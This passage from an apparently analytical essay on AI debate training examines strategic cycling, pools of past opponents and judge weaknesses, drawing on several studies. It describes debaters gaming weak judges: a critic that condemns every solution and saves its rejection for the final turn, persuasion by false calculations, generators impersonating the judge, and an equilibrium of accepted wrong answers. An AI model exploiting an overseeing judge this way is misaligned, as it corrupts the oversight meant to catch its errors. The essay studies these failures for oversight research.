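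A long strategic cycle would have looked different. Each new strategy beats the one it answers, so later checkpoints would keep beating slightly older opponents until training stopped. How visible this is depends on the length of the cycle. Take the game in which a verifier can look for only one of two errors, and let X and Y, each between −1 and 1, measure how far the verifier and the prover lean towards error A. The catch rate is then

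0.55 + 0.35·X·Y.

If both players swing smoothly through their full range, with the verifier a quarter of a cycle behind the prover, a verifier from 5 per cent of training later catches more errors by an average of

0.175 · sin(2π · 5/P),

where P is the length of a full cycle as a percentage of training.

| Length of a full cycle | Average advantage of the later verifier |
|---|---|
| 5% of training | 0 |
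| 7% | −17 points |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | +18 points |
| 50% | +10 points |
| 100% | +5 points |

A window of 5 per cent is therefore good at detecting large cycles that last between about one seventh and one half of training, and the lack of a consistent advantage after the 40 per cent mark is evidence against such cycles. It can miss shorter ones. If a cycle lasted exactly 5 per cent of training, the checkpoints being compared would play identically. If it lasted 10 per cent, the differences would be large but would change sign from one comparison to the next, which could look like noise. A very slow cycle would look like steady progress, but accuracy also rose early in this run, so some of the early progress must have been real.

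The window can't detect forgetting of much older opponents. A generator might no longer be able to answer a type of criticism that critics stopped using long ago, and only a match against a critic that used it would show this. With a checkpoint at every 5 per cent of training, the comparison covers 58 of the 400 possible pairings of generator and critic.

The low learning rate may also have hidden a tendency to cycle. In the two-error game with no bonus for randomness, the players' distance from equilibrium grows by about 25 per cent per cycle at the step size used earlier to illustrate entropy regularization, and by about 6 per cent with steps a quarter as large. Debaters trained at a normal learning rate might cycle more.

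### How other experiments chose opponents

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to debate questions about short stories, with the two sides defending opposite answers. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The opponent was always a copy of the current model. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side by the end of the debate.

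Training had two rounds. In the second, the model started again from its original weights and trained on the preferences from both rounds. Each round contributed 7,512 pairs of speeches, so half of the final training data came from earlier debaters. This gave the model some history in the form of stored speeches, but it never debated an earlier version of itself during training.

The final model won 67 per cent of its debates against the average checkpoint, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the final model than between copies of the starting one. The win rate rose steadily with training, but this does not rule out cycling. All the trained checkpoints came from the second round, when the data were already fixed, so the models were not adapting to a changing opponent. Two rounds are also too few to complete a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

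These debates may have had little scope for strategic cycling. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate and 75 per cent after reading arguments for both sides by models that couldn't see each other's speeches. One-turn debates, which allow no rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. If a speech wins through its own evidence and not by answering the opponent, the game is close to transitive, and a debater that beats the latest version will usually beat the older ones too.

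*Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) also used self-play, on school competition mathematics. A proposer solved the problem, a critic attacked the solution, and a much smaller model judged it. The proposer's final accuracy was between that of a proposer trained with the judge alone and that of one trained on the right answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language.

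In the four-turn version, the critic would agree that the solution looked correct, then reject it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the proposer kept improving. These results come from one random seed. The critic had settled on a strategy that worked, so the problem was a weakness in the judge and the rules, not a cycle.

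*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained a prover that breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator that gives each one a probability of being true. The two had separate weights, and the estimator updated five times as often as the prover. Their scores rose and fell throughout training with no lasting improvement. The prover barely moved from its starting policy, and the estimator's scores also fluctuated widely when neither model was training, so these swings are not evidence of cycling. Training against past opponents would not have stabilised the scores, because the models were hardly learning.

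An earlier project planned to use a population to train the judge rather than the debaters. In the protocol Anthropic (2023) described, the judge learns from a fixed population of debaters, on questions with known answers, while the debaters use self-play. At least on a small scale, cost is unlikely to be the main reason that nobody has trained debaters against a pool, since Wells and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps cost them about $250.

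### Does the critic need to train at all?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as frozen critics. The generator did no better than with no critic, and sometimes did worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential.

This is only weak evidence against a pool of past critics. A single frozen critic is a fixed target, so the generator can learn which errors it misses, after which the critic no longer constrains it. A growing pool adds a new critic whenever the generator changes, and usually includes the current one as well. Unlike the frozen critics, those in the pool have also trained on this game with this judge. The experiment resembles running PSRO with one opponent and never adding another, which nobody would expect to work well.

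Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had a weaker model judge the results. They could then simulate stronger debaters without updating any weights. For a stronger proposer, they chose the solution that did best among several, and for a stronger critic, they chose the most damaging critique.

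Adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate on all three kinds of task. Strengthening the critic by selecting the best of ten critiques made almost no further difference on average. A fixed critic therefore provided nearly all the benefit in this study, but almost none in Kenton and colleagues' training.

A likely reason for the conflict is that choosing among solutions to one problem is a much weaker form of learning than updating a model. A trained generator can discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at solving them, which suggests that such tricks are fairly general. But the two studies also used different tasks, models and judges, and Arcadia Alignment's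 main results cover only 28 problems.

In a follow-up note to the Arcadia study, most of the benefit from extra critiques came from averaging over many ordinary ones, and choosing the most damaging ones added little except in one setting. A pool of past critics would also give the generator more varied critiques, so to show that using past critics itself helps, researchers would have to compare the pool with an equal number of critiques from the current critic.

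Some old critics may be too weak to help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models without training them. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution less often when it had a critique to read. Researchers should therefore choose critics for the pool by how accurately they classify solutions, which can be measured on problems with known answers.

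### When the judge can be fooled

The theory of training against the past extends to debate. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider a debater that picks the speech that would have scored best against its opponent's entire history, with random noise added to the scores. The debater's regret is how much more it would have earned by giving the best single speech every time. After T rounds with N possible speeches, its average regret per round is of order √(ln N / T). If both debaters keep their average regret low in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach equilibrium.

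With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible speeches, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants, and each round needs a best response. The paper's experiments added noise to debates between untrained copies of GPT-3.5 and did not use past debaters.

A more basic limit is that the payoffs in this theory are the judge's scores. The two-error game shows why this matters. Suppose a generator can submit a correct solution or a wrong one with error A or B, and a critic has time to look for only one kind of error. The generator wants the judge to accept the solution, and the critic wants the judge to reject it. Suppose also that the judge rejects 40 per cent of correct solutions because the critic can always find something to complain about.

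| Chance that the judge rejects the solution | Wrong, with error A | Wrong, with error B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic looks for A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Critic looks for B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If each side responds only to the other's latest move, the generator never learns to be correct. While the critic looks for error A, it rejects solutions that hide error B only 20 per cent of the time, so the generator hides B. Once the critic looks for B, the generator returns to hiding A. A critic that splits its attention evenly between the two rejects solutions with either error 55 per cent of the time, and correct solutions only 40 per cent. If both sides use fictitious play, the generator's average strategy approaches giving correct solutions every time. This is the best case for using past opponents in debate, because here they end the cycle and lead to an honest equilibrium.

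Now suppose the judge has trouble following objections about error B and believes only a third of the valid ones. The 0.9 in the second row falls to 0.3, and nothing else changes. The critic's best mixture is now to look for A one eighth of the time. The generator's best reply is to be wrong every time, hiding A in one eighth of its solutions and B in the rest, for a rejection rate of

0.9/8 + 0.2 · 7/8 = 0.2875.

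That is lower than the 40 per cent for a correct solution, so the generator has no incentive to be correct. Fictitious play now leads to an equilibrium in which every solution is wrong and the judge accepts 71 per cent of them. The critic finds the error about 75 per cent of the time, but the judge often rejects its criticism. The models have stopped cycling and their exploitability is zero, so the usual measures would count the training as a success.

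Past opponents even make the outcome slightly worse in this example. If the two sides answered only each other's latest moves and spent equal time at each point of the cycle, the judge would reject 40 per cent of the wrong solutions on average, compared with fewer than 29 per cent at the equilibrium.

Real judges make mistakes of this kind. In an example from the Arcadia study, a critic attacked a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a small network. On one input the formula gives 6, and the critic said the right answer was 4. The critic completely persuaded the judge, but the right answer is 5. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but had accepted a false calculation as proof. A critic trained with this judge could earn the same reward for a false calculation about a correct formula.

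Fixing the judge is a separate and difficult problem. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. AI judges do not seem to be a reliable substitute for human ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Panels of several AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy.

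### What old critics might preserve

The best reply to this argument is that a critic may have been more useful earlier in training than at the end. By the end, Wells and colleagues' critic condemned every solution, and Kenton and colleagues' critic had stopped conceding. Earlier checkpoints of the critic would still distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, so a generator that trained against some of them would still have an incentive to produce correct solutions.

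Suppose the newest critic is so harsh that the judge accepts only 10 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Being correct then gains the generator just 5 percentage points. With an older critic, the judge accepts 80 per cent of correct solutions and 30 per cent of wrong ones, a difference of 50 points. If a fifth of the debates use the older critic, the average gain from being correct is

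0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 points,

nearly three times as much. Bansal and colleagues' simulated ants benefited from old opponents for a similar reason.

This benefit depends on how the pool is weighted. The judge's scores make the harsh critic the stronger player against both right and wrong solutions, so double oracle would give the older critic no weight. AlphaStar's (1 − x)² rule would give the older kind only about 5 per cent of the games against past opponents if the pool held equal numbers of both critics and the generator were always correct. Methods that favour the strongest opponents would select the critics that are best at exploiting the judge. Uniform sampling would be safer, and weighting critics by their accuracy on problems with known answers would be better than either.

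Old critics also have limits that no weighting can remove. They don't change the current critic's incentives, so it will keep making harsh attacks as long as they work. Nor can old critics help with errors that the judge has never understood. In the game with the changed payoff, however many critics in the pool look for B, the judge still believes only a third of what they find.

### Obstacles specific to debate

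Kenton and colleagues saved memory by using one set of weights for both roles. Playing against a past critic would require a second, frozen network and give up that saving. Sharing weights may also cause forgetting that past opponents don't directly address, because an update that improves the generator can damage the critic even if the critic's opponents haven't changed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other but didn't test separate networks.

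Debates with several turns also need some old debaters to be running, because stored text can't respond to a new argument. How many depends on which turn is being trained. Kenton and colleagues pick one turn at random in each debate, sample several versions of it, and then play each version to the end. With past opponents, this would require the following:

| Turn being trained | Solution and critique only | With a final rebuttal |
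|---|---|---|
| Solution | A running old critic | A running old critic |
| Critique | Stored old solutions | Stored old solutions, and a running old generator to write the rebuttals |
| Rebuttal | Not used | Stored solutions and old critiques of them |

In the shorter format, the critic could train against past opponents with as little compute as a verifier does. Rebuttals remove most of that advantage, and they are most useful when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, adding a rebuttal made its verdicts hold up better during training, but it made no difference with the normal judge.

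A final difficulty arises if the judge changes. The experiments by Kenton, Arnesen and Wells and their colleagues all kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained, so a win meant the same thing throughout. Developers who discover that debaters are exploiting the judge will want to retrain it, and the stored rewards and win rates will then reflect the old judge's decisions. The developers can have the new judge score the old transcripts without running new debates. But those transcripts show what debaters did to persuade the old judge, and an old critic that won by writing at length may be useless in front of a judge that ignores length. A payoff table for choosing opponents would therefore need new debates.

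*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a small experiment in which debaters reveal parts of an image to a judge that must classify it, and the judge keeps training on the current debates. Such a judge could forget how to handle old tricks, just as a verifier can, and training it on stored debates with known answers would counter this. Past debates may therefore be more useful for training the judge than past debaters are as opponents.
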